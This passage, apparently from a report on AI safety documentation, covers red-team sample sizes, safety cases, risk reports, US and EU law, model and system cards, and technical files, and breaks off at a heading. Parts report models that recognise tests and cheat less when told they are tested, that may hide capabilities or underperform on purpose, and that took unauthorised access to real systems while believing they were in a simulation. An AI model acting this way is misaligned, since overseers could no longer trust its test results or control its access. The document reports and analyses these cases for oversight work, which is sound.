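Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts to get ransomware from the model, and every attempt fails. It would be a mistake to conclude that the safeguards never fail. If *p* is the chance that they fail on any one attempt, the chance of seeing no failures is:

P(no failures in 300 attempts) = (1 − p)^300

With a failure rate of 1%, this comes to 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rate of 1% or higher would therefore produce a clean result no more than about one time in twenty, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that it is. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests:

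| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 10,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 10 |

The ransomware case needs a failure rate of 0.1% or less, so 300 tests without a failure are too few by a factor of ten. The provider could run 3,000 tests, add a safeguard such as closing suspicious accounts, or make a weaker claim. If one of the 300 tests had produced a failure, the bound would have risen to about 1.6%.

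Independent tests are hard to achieve. A red team that tries 30 attacks in ten wordings each has made 300 attempts, but if the safeguards treat all ten wordings alike, these count as only about 30 independent tests, and the bound is close to 10%. A buyer who is told about "300 tests" should ask how many different attacks they included.

Direct testing is impractical for showing that a risk is very low. RobotCorp's claim concerns the chance of harm over a three-month period, so each trial would have to last three months. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 periods without harm, or 7,500 years. RobotCorp could run many copies of the agent at once, but the copies share faults, so their trials would not be independent. A developer making a safety case like this has to split the claim into smaller ones that it can test, and then defend how it combines them.

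### When the model recognises the test

All these figures assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but models can increasingly tell the two apart. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both evaluations and real use and asked which were evaluations. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92%.

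A model's ability to recognise a test matters less if it doesn't change what the model does. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results.

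A small experiment suggests that some models cheat less when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment, but the nearly fivefold drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to ignore.

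If the safeguards in the ransomware case also failed five times as often in use as in tests, a tested rate of 0.1% would mean 500 failures instead of 100. To detect this, the provider would have to run the same requests with and without signs of a test, replay real conversations, or watch what happens after release. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they reduce only the error from a small sample. A safety case about how a model itself will behave is much more exposed to this problem than the misuse case, where a separate filter doesn't become stricter when the model suspects a test.

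Models also mistake real environments for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In one case, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, Mythos 5 by Anthropic's own account recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". So a model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested is unreliable, because it can mistake a test for real use or real use for a test. A criminal could also tell it that it is being tested.

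### Looking for support instead of faults

The main objection to safety cases is that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, gave this warning in 2011, before modern AI. She recommended that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. In the ransomware case, an author looking for faults would also test in Russian, rather than stop after 3,000 clean tests in English.

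The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that authors would start by thinking about what could go wrong.

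Supporters of safety cases have three main replies. The first is that authors can record their doubts as "defeaters", as the imaginary authors at RobotCorp do. In the ransomware case, one defeater might read "no tester spoke Russian", and the author would have to answer it or weaken the claim. This helps, but the people who want the conclusion to hold still choose which doubts to record.

Companies can also ask for dissent. Anthropic (2025) had an internal Stress-Testing Team review the full text of its first pilot risk report. Its policy now gives employees channels to report violations and lets them ask informally whether something might be one. These measures improve on having only the authors check a report, although the reviewers still work for the company.

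Outside review has produced the clearest results so far. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR responded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

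A reviewer who sees only the written safety case has to trust the author's facts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can inspect the systems and talk to the staff. In the first such pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

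The second pilot shows how easily access can fall short. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, developers could redact sensitive information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

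An outside evaluator can also write the report itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Having an outside evaluator write the report removes the author's incentive to defend its own product, but the evaluator still depends on the companies for information.

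### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

A risk report gives a developer's overall judgement, so it is broader than the safety case for a single release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is one of the most detailed so far. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. It deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

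The misalignment part is close to a safety case. Anthropic defines misalignment, roughly, as something going on inside a model that could affect its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. "Pervasive" misalignment would occur across a broad range of inputs. "Context-dependent" misalignment would occur only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, Anthropic splits the risk into factors:

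Expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent

It then makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely.
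4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers is low.

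Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is low. In February it had called it very low.

The weakest premise is probably Claim 1, because so many of the others depend on it. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic itself acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of being present and that safeguards would let through 10% of the harm. Multiplying these gives an expected harm of 0.1% of the possible harm. If the model can hide what it is doing, clean alignment tests are weaker evidence and monitoring catches less, so the multiplication is still valid but one false premise has made both inputs too low. If they should have been 10% and 80%, the expected harm is 8%, or 80 times as much.

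The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests in which the models were bad at hiding their reasoning and actions. A model that recognised such a test could do badly on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now and finds some reassurance in the interpretability evidence. But Anthropic disclosed that some of its training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. This could weaken the evidence for Claim 1, because grading can teach a model to leave out whatever the grader dislikes.

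Claim 7 is also doubtful. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting flaws in code to help future models, but excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz objects that much of what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer was incidental harm, which such a list would miss. He also doubts that monitoring would catch as much as Claim 5 requires, since Anthropic had failed to notice that about 141,000 test runs might have had internet access. It began reviewing them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

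Anthropic supports Claim 3 partly by pointing out that its earlier models did not turn out to have this kind of misalignment. This is reasonable evidence, but it resembles the argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. To its credit, Anthropic also argues from how it trained the models, from experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and from its alignment tests.

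The public version leaves some things out. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting text: it would increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The February 2026 report withheld an entire appendix. Only a reviewer with the full text can judge such decisions. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions as well as the argument.

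METR later reviewed two parts of the August report under quite different terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is significant because crossing a threshold is supposed to have consequences even if no one expects a catastrophe.

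The misalignment argument got a lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The misalignment section, which depends on Claim 1, was the one whose reviewers had no independent way to check it. Anthropic's policy also allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an external review, but according to Mowshowitz the Trust had not done so for this report.

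In fairness to Anthropic, many of these faults are public because the company disclosed them, and a vaguer report would have been harder to criticise. GovAI welcomes the transparency of risk reports but observes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Providers of the most capable models who sign the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) agree under Commitment 7 to write a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. They must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, they must justify their judgement that the systemic risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are much like defeaters. They must also include available reports from outside evaluators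 and keep the Model Report up to date.

The public may see much less, because under Measure 10.2 providers publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The screening firm would therefore get at most a high-level account of the results and safeguards, without the argument that the AI Office receives.

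California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. A frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report covering basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Much of this can go into a system card. Because the law requires only summaries of the assessments, a developer can comply without setting out a full argument that its model is safe.

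Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. This covers a gap that release documents leave, since the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, but the public doesn't get these summaries. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That excludes harms such as a model unfairly rejecting thousands of job applicants.

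SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. For someone downstream, this prohibition may be more useful than additional test results, because it gives the developer a legal reason not to overstate its results.

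New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law closely tracks California's. Developers will have to publish information about their models, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises them to prepare a safety framework and review it at least once a year.

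The biggest difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's law may be who enforces them. The RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules, so the duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some other provisions a marked departure from California's law.

Illinois has gone further on outside checking. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including its requirements for their safety frameworks. The audit could catch a developer that skips a promised test, but a developer could pass it with a safety case whose main premise is wrong.

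## Model cards and system cards

A developer can put much of what California requires it to publish into a system card. This card may be the only detailed account of a model that the screening firm can read without negotiating a contract. System cards grew out of model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as one- or two-page records to accompany every released model. Until then, developers had mainly compared models by their scores on a whole test dataset, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022).

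The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who developed the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they rule out |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any cut-off scores |
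| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developers chose them and how they prepared them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developers did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

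The section on intended use is inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". A firm whose users type one-line answers would then know to choose another model.

Under "factors", developers list what could plausibly affect performance and, separately, what they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. For example, skin type matters to a face detector, but the developers may have no test photographs labelled by skin type. A buyer may learn more from that gap than from the test results, because it shows what the developers have not tested.

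### Why results by group matter

Suppose a screening tool judges 95% of 10,000 applicants correctly, but is right only 70% of the time about a group that makes up a tenth of them. Its accuracy for everyone else must then be:

(0.95 − 0.10 × 0.70) / 0.90 ≈ 0.978

The tool makes 300 mistakes about the 1,000 people in the group and 200 about the other 9,000 applicants, so it is right about 70% of the group and 97.8% of everyone else. The group is a tenth of the applicants but accounts for 60% of the mistakes. A developer that published only the overall accuracy of 95% would be reporting a true figure, but readers would not see this difference.

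Results by group also let a buyer estimate how accurate the tool will be for its own applicants. If the same group makes up 40% of the people who apply to the retail chain, the tool's accuracy there will be nearer 87% than 95%, assuming it does as well on each group as it did in the test. The chain can't calculate this from the overall figure.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the point with Perspective API's classifier, which estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. They tested it on template sentences, swapping one identity term for another. The first version did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian". By the fifth version, after the team had worked on the problem, it performed much more evenly across terms. Some users had noticed the fault in the first version, and a model card at launch might have led the team to find it sooner.

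The kind of mistake a model makes also matters. The paper's other example is a smile detector. When it classified older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole. Someone choosing cheerful pictures for a photo album could tolerate either fault. In hiring, an employer may worry most about interviewing unsuitable people, while a suitable applicant worries about being overlooked. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

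Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time can still hide a problem. In a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A card with one table for sex and another for race could lead readers to the same mistake as the judges by hiding a model's poor performance on Black women.

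Combining characteristics soon makes the groups very small. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so a test on 2,000 CVs has an average of only 50 for each. If the tool judges 35 of those 50 correctly, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals to show this uncertainty. The developers also need to know who belongs to which group, and they may have no right to guess. The paper recommends using people's own descriptions of themselves or clearly marking the labels as somebody's perception.

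### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

A datasheet for a dataset describes the data that go into a model. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where manufacturers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under different conditions. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to complement datasheets. In the hiring example, a datasheet might show that most of the training CVs came from one country, and a model card would show how well the model handles CVs from elsewhere.

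IBM's FactSheets describe an AI service. Developers typically access such a service through an API, and it may combine many models trained on different datasets, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) explains. A customer with a model card for each model would still not know how well the models work together.

System cards cover more than the performance of a single model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the concept, which is based on the view that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. By 2025 Meta had published 22 system cards, many of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them.

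Companies now use these labels loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards" that are mostly about models. Microsoft has "Transparency Notes" with similar contents. Google publishes model cards, but it put its safety findings on one recent model into the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls one document of more than 200 pages both a "model card" and a "system card".

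No standard sets out what a model card or a system card must contain. Developers also now sell models together with safeguards, so it is hard to describe one without the other. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A card about the model alone would leave out the main difference between the two products.

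Even so, a model provider's "system card" doesn't cover the screening firm's system, which the firm has to document itself.

### Inside a frontier system card

The following table combines the main parts of two cards from autumn 2026. One is the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The other is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

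| Part | What it covers | Whom it serves most |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A summary of the data and methods | Safety researchers |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Safety researchers; the public, for the overall ratings |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | Responses to harmful requests, and attempts to get around the safeguards | Product builders |
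| Prompt injection | Resistance to instructions hidden in material the model reads | Product builders |
| Hallucinations and health | Factual errors, and answers to medical questions | Product builders and the public |
| Alignment | Deception, reward hacking, ignored restrictions and escapes from test environments | Safety researchers; firms that build agents |
| Monitorability | Whether monitors can detect misbehaviour, for example from a model's written reasoning | Safety researchers |
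| Internal use | The model's use inside the company | Safety researchers |
| Outside evaluations | Tests by organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute | All three |
| Model welfare (Claude card) | The model's own possible welfare | Safety researchers and the public |

These cards are most useful to safety researchers. The GPT-6 Astra card has about 50 pages on alignment and monitorability, about four on jailbreaks and prompt injection combined, and about one on hallucinations. That may fairly reflect OpenAI's concerns, but a firm that wants to know how often the model will invent a qualification has only the page on hallucinations to consult.

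The biology tests in the Claude card show how much detail researchers get. Teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, and graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging whether an idea was new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached Anthropic's next biology threshold, but complains that the card doesn't make clear what result would have met it. Without knowing that, researchers can see that the model has improved but can't check Anthropic's decision that it fell short of the threshold.

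Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon first covers the model's safeguards, including monitoring after launch and a trusted access programme, and then its dangerous capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it covers, in order, the possible threats, the company's two threshold levels, outside tests, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. A researcher can follow the reasoning through these steps. The opening part will probably be more useful to a product builder, because it covers protections that come with the model.

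The public mostly sees the ratings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its two new models, Astra and Sol, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, but rated only Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. These ratings matter to people worried about where AI is heading, but an employer can't use them to choose between two screening tools.

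A very long card can still omit information that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in a two-page card. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, lists the architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 among the details Anthropic did not disclose. In their original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues allowed for trade secrets but asked developers for at least basic facts about the mix of groups in the training data.

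Finding the right card also takes some care. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, for updated versions of two other models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documented GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered new versions of both Astra and Sol on 17 November. A firm that knows only that its product runs on "GPT-6 Sol" can't tell which results apply to the product.

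### Proposals for better cards

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They also doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. Several later proposals try to standardise cards at least partly.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, which developers would update as they find and fix problems. Each safety hazard would get its own identifier, much as security flaws in ordinary software have CVE numbers. They also want more of the card's content to be machine-readable. If a model provider fixed a fault that made its model invent employment dates, the screening firm's software could automatically check whether the firm was using a corrected version.

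This would suit the CV reader better than the model. A software patch can remove a flaw completely, but retraining may only make a model invent dates less often. A card that lists such a hazard as "fixed" would therefore need to give the error rates before and after retraining. Someone would also have to decide when two reports describe the same hazard, which is harder for a pattern of bad answers than for a faulty line of code.

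In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) focus on test results. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed practitioners and built an online tool that gathers published results into one format. The tool traces each score to a specific test. For example, it traces a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. It also flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported the score and whether sources disagree. Researchers and policymakers can view the same evidence in different ways, which could help with the problem of giving every reader the same long card.

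The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Its main findings are:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test.
- Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers supplied none of these settings, and the outsiders supplied 16.6%.
- The documentation for a typical benchmark is 10.7% complete.
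- Only one party has reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The completeness figure depends on the team's list of what a developer should publish, and the tool may miss details published somewhere unusual. The disagreement figure comes from the small minority of results that more than one party has reported, which may not be typical. But the missing settings make even honest disagreements hard to resolve. If the provider reports 90% and the screening firm gets 82%, the firm can't tell whether the model has changed or the provider used a better prompt.

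STREAM is a standard for how developers report evaluations in their model reports, starting with tests for chemical and biological risks. It asks developers to explain, among other things, which threat a test relates to, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and how people do on the same test. Reuel and colleagues say it provides only partial or indirect coverage as a reporting framework. It should be fairly easy to adopt because developers can follow it in the cards they already write. Its approach would also work for hiring, where a model's score for reading CVs is easier to interpret next to an experienced recruiter's score.

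### What a card for downstream users should contain

A firm that builds on a model has to decide whether to use it, what to add and when to test again. A card that supports these decisions could be quite short, with links to the longer safety evidence. In the invented example entries below, a model provider is writing for firms such as the screening company.

| Item | Example entry | Decision it informs |
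|---|---|---|
| Exact version and settings tested | Version 4.2 of 3 November, medium reasoning effort, no web access | Whether the results apply to the firm's own set-up |
| Intended and excluded uses | For summarising and comparing documents; not for rejecting people without human review | Whether to build the product on this model |
| Results by condition, with uncertainty | Extracts job dates correctly from 96% of English CVs (95–97%) and 81% of Polish ones (74–87%) | Which languages to support, and where to add human checks |
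| Known failures | Sometimes reads straight across two-column pages | What to test for and work around |
| Safeguards and who runs them | Provider blocks requests for malware; customer must check files for hidden instructions | What the firm has to build itself |
| Residual risks | With all safeguards on, 2% of hidden instructions in test files still worked | Which permissions to give the tool, and whether to accept the risk |
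| Contact | A monitored address for faults, with a reply within two working days | Whom to alert, and whether to suspend the tool while waiting |
| Change history | 12 November: corrected the Polish result. 1 December: new filter, tests repeated | When to test again |

The settings matter because a model can perform differently at different levels of reasoning effort. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected the effort level at which Fable did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". It also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anthropic corrected these small errors within two days, but a customer who had read only the first version might have paid for maximum effort and got worse results.

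The provider should be specific about which uses it excludes. It has a reason to rule out everything risky, because that shifts responsibility to its customers. But if it excludes "all high-stakes decisions" while marketing the model to recruitment firms, the exclusion doesn't help a firm that screens CVs judge whether the model is suitable. With an exclusion such as "Do not use on handwritten applications", the firm would at least know which CVs to send to a person.

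A provider can't test every condition its customers will meet, but it can use the distinction Mitchell and colleagues made under "factors" to list the untested conditions that probably matter. If Hungarian CVs are on that list, the screening firm knows to run its own test before it sells the tool in Hungary.

The entry on safeguards should say who checks for hidden instructions, so that the provider and the firm don't each assume the other is doing it. It should also explain what the safeguards might block by mistake. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic warned that the extra precautions in Claude Fable 5 could hinder performance inappropriately. The CV of a penetration tester or a virologist could plausibly trigger a cybersecurity or biology filter, and the firm would have to pass such CVs to a person.

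Known failures and residual risks need separate entries because the firm responds to them differently. It can write code to handle two-column pages, but since it can't remove the 2% of hidden instructions that still work, it has to restrict the tool's permissions. A general rating of the model's catastrophic risk as "low" doesn't help with either problem.

Providers will probably find change history the hardest item to maintain. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. The same rule would work well for cards. If the provider replaced the filter on 1 December, the 2% figure would be removed from the card until someone repeated the test, and the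 screening firm would know not to rely on it.

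## The technical file and the instructions for use

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to write a technical file, which the Act calls "technical documentation", before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. A model card, by contrast, helps a company decide whether to build on a model. In the hiring example, the screening firm writes the technical file, and the retail chain gets the instructions for use, which explain how to operate the tool and what its limits are.

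The Act doesn't require the firm to publish the file, and most of it will probably stay confidential. The national authority that supervises the market can demand the file. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can also get it through that authority if they need it for their work. A rejected applicant has no such right, so the best route is probably to complain to an equality body, which may then request the file.

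The firm must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market, according to *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a copy of the rule published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Few models rented over an API will stay available that long. If an authority asks in 2035 about a tool the firm first sold in 2028, the model provider may have withdrawn the model years earlier, in which case nobody could repeat the tests. The firm would be wise to keep the test CVs and the tool's answers as well as the scores.

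### The nine points of Annex IV

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents. In the table, the entries for the screening tool are invented.

| Point | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Version 3.2, which replaces 3.1, ranks applications for shop and warehouse jobs so that a recruiter can review them. It reads the employer's applicant database and runs on version 4.2 of the provider's model. Screenshots and instructions attached. | "An AI-powered hiring platform" |
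| 2. Parts and development | The full prompt, the ranking rule and the reasons for both; the model's settings; where the test CVs came from; security measures; test reports with dates and signatures | "Uses a leading language model", with a link to the model card |
| 3. Performance, limits and control | The tool shortlists 80% of suitable applicants, but 71% of those with a career break. It misreads some two-column CVs. Recruiters read every CV in the ten places below the cut-off. | "95% accurate, with a human in the loop" |
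| 4. Why the metrics are appropriate | Why the firm counts the suitable applicants the tool misses, and why agreement with past recruiters isn't enough | "We use industry-standard metrics" |
| 5. Risk management | For career breaks: limit of two places set on 3 March, result of eight places on 10 March, the change the firm made, and the result of the new test | A copy of the company's risk policy |
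| 6. Changes | 14 May: new prompt. Repeated the test on 500 pairs of CVs. A two-year gap now costs 1.6 places. | "Various improvements and bug fixes" |
| 7. Standards | EN 18286:2026 for quality management; the firm's own methods, in detail, wherever it applied no harmonised standard | "Complies with all applicable standards" |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A signed copy that covers version 3.2 | An ISO certificate, or a declaration for version 2 |
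| 9. Monitoring after sale | Every quarter the firm collects complaints and overrides from employers and repeats the main tests. A named manager suspends the tool if a gap costs more than two places. | "Customers can contact support at any time" |

The inadequate entries could all be true. The firm may well use a leading language model, but an official couldn't work out from that why the tool ranked one applicant above another.

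Point 2 is the longest, and the hardest for a firm that rents its model. The firm must explain how it used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems, and it can do that. But it must also describe the training data "where relevant", and it has never seen the model's training data. It can ask the model provider and record the answer. If the provider doesn't answer, the firm should write that it doesn't know and then describe the tests it ran instead. It shouldn't paste in the model card, which describes a different product.

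The Act's rules on data quality may help here. They cover only the test data when development doesn't involve training a model. A firm that only writes prompts seems to qualify for this narrower coverage, but that is arguable because somebody did train the model inside its product.

Point 2 also covers changes the firm plans in advance. A change foreseen in this way isn't a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment. For example, the firm might write that it will move to each minor update of the model if tests on the same 2,000 CVs show no drop for any listed group. An update that passes should then count as foreseen. If the firm writes only "We may update the model from time to time", an authority has nothing to compare the update with. I doubt even a good entry would cover a switch to another company's model.

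Point 3 requires accuracy figures for specific groups, and the firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health to measure them. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The amended Act permits this use for finding and correcting bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The firm must also restrict access, delete the data afterwards and not pass it to anyone else. So the firm should start with invented CVs, like the pairs it used to test career breaks. The amendment extends the permission to deployers, so the retail chain could test the tool on its own applicants under the same conditions and send the firm the percentages without the personal data.

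Point 4 matters because the choice of metric can make a useless tool look good. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everybody is right about 950 of them, or 95%. A tool that shortlists 40 of the suitable applicants and 60 of the others is right about 40 + 890 = 930, or 93%. The second tool is clearly better despite its lower accuracy. Agreement with past recruiters is a flawed metric for a different reason. If those recruiters marked people down for career breaks, a tool that copies them scores well.

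### Templates for the file

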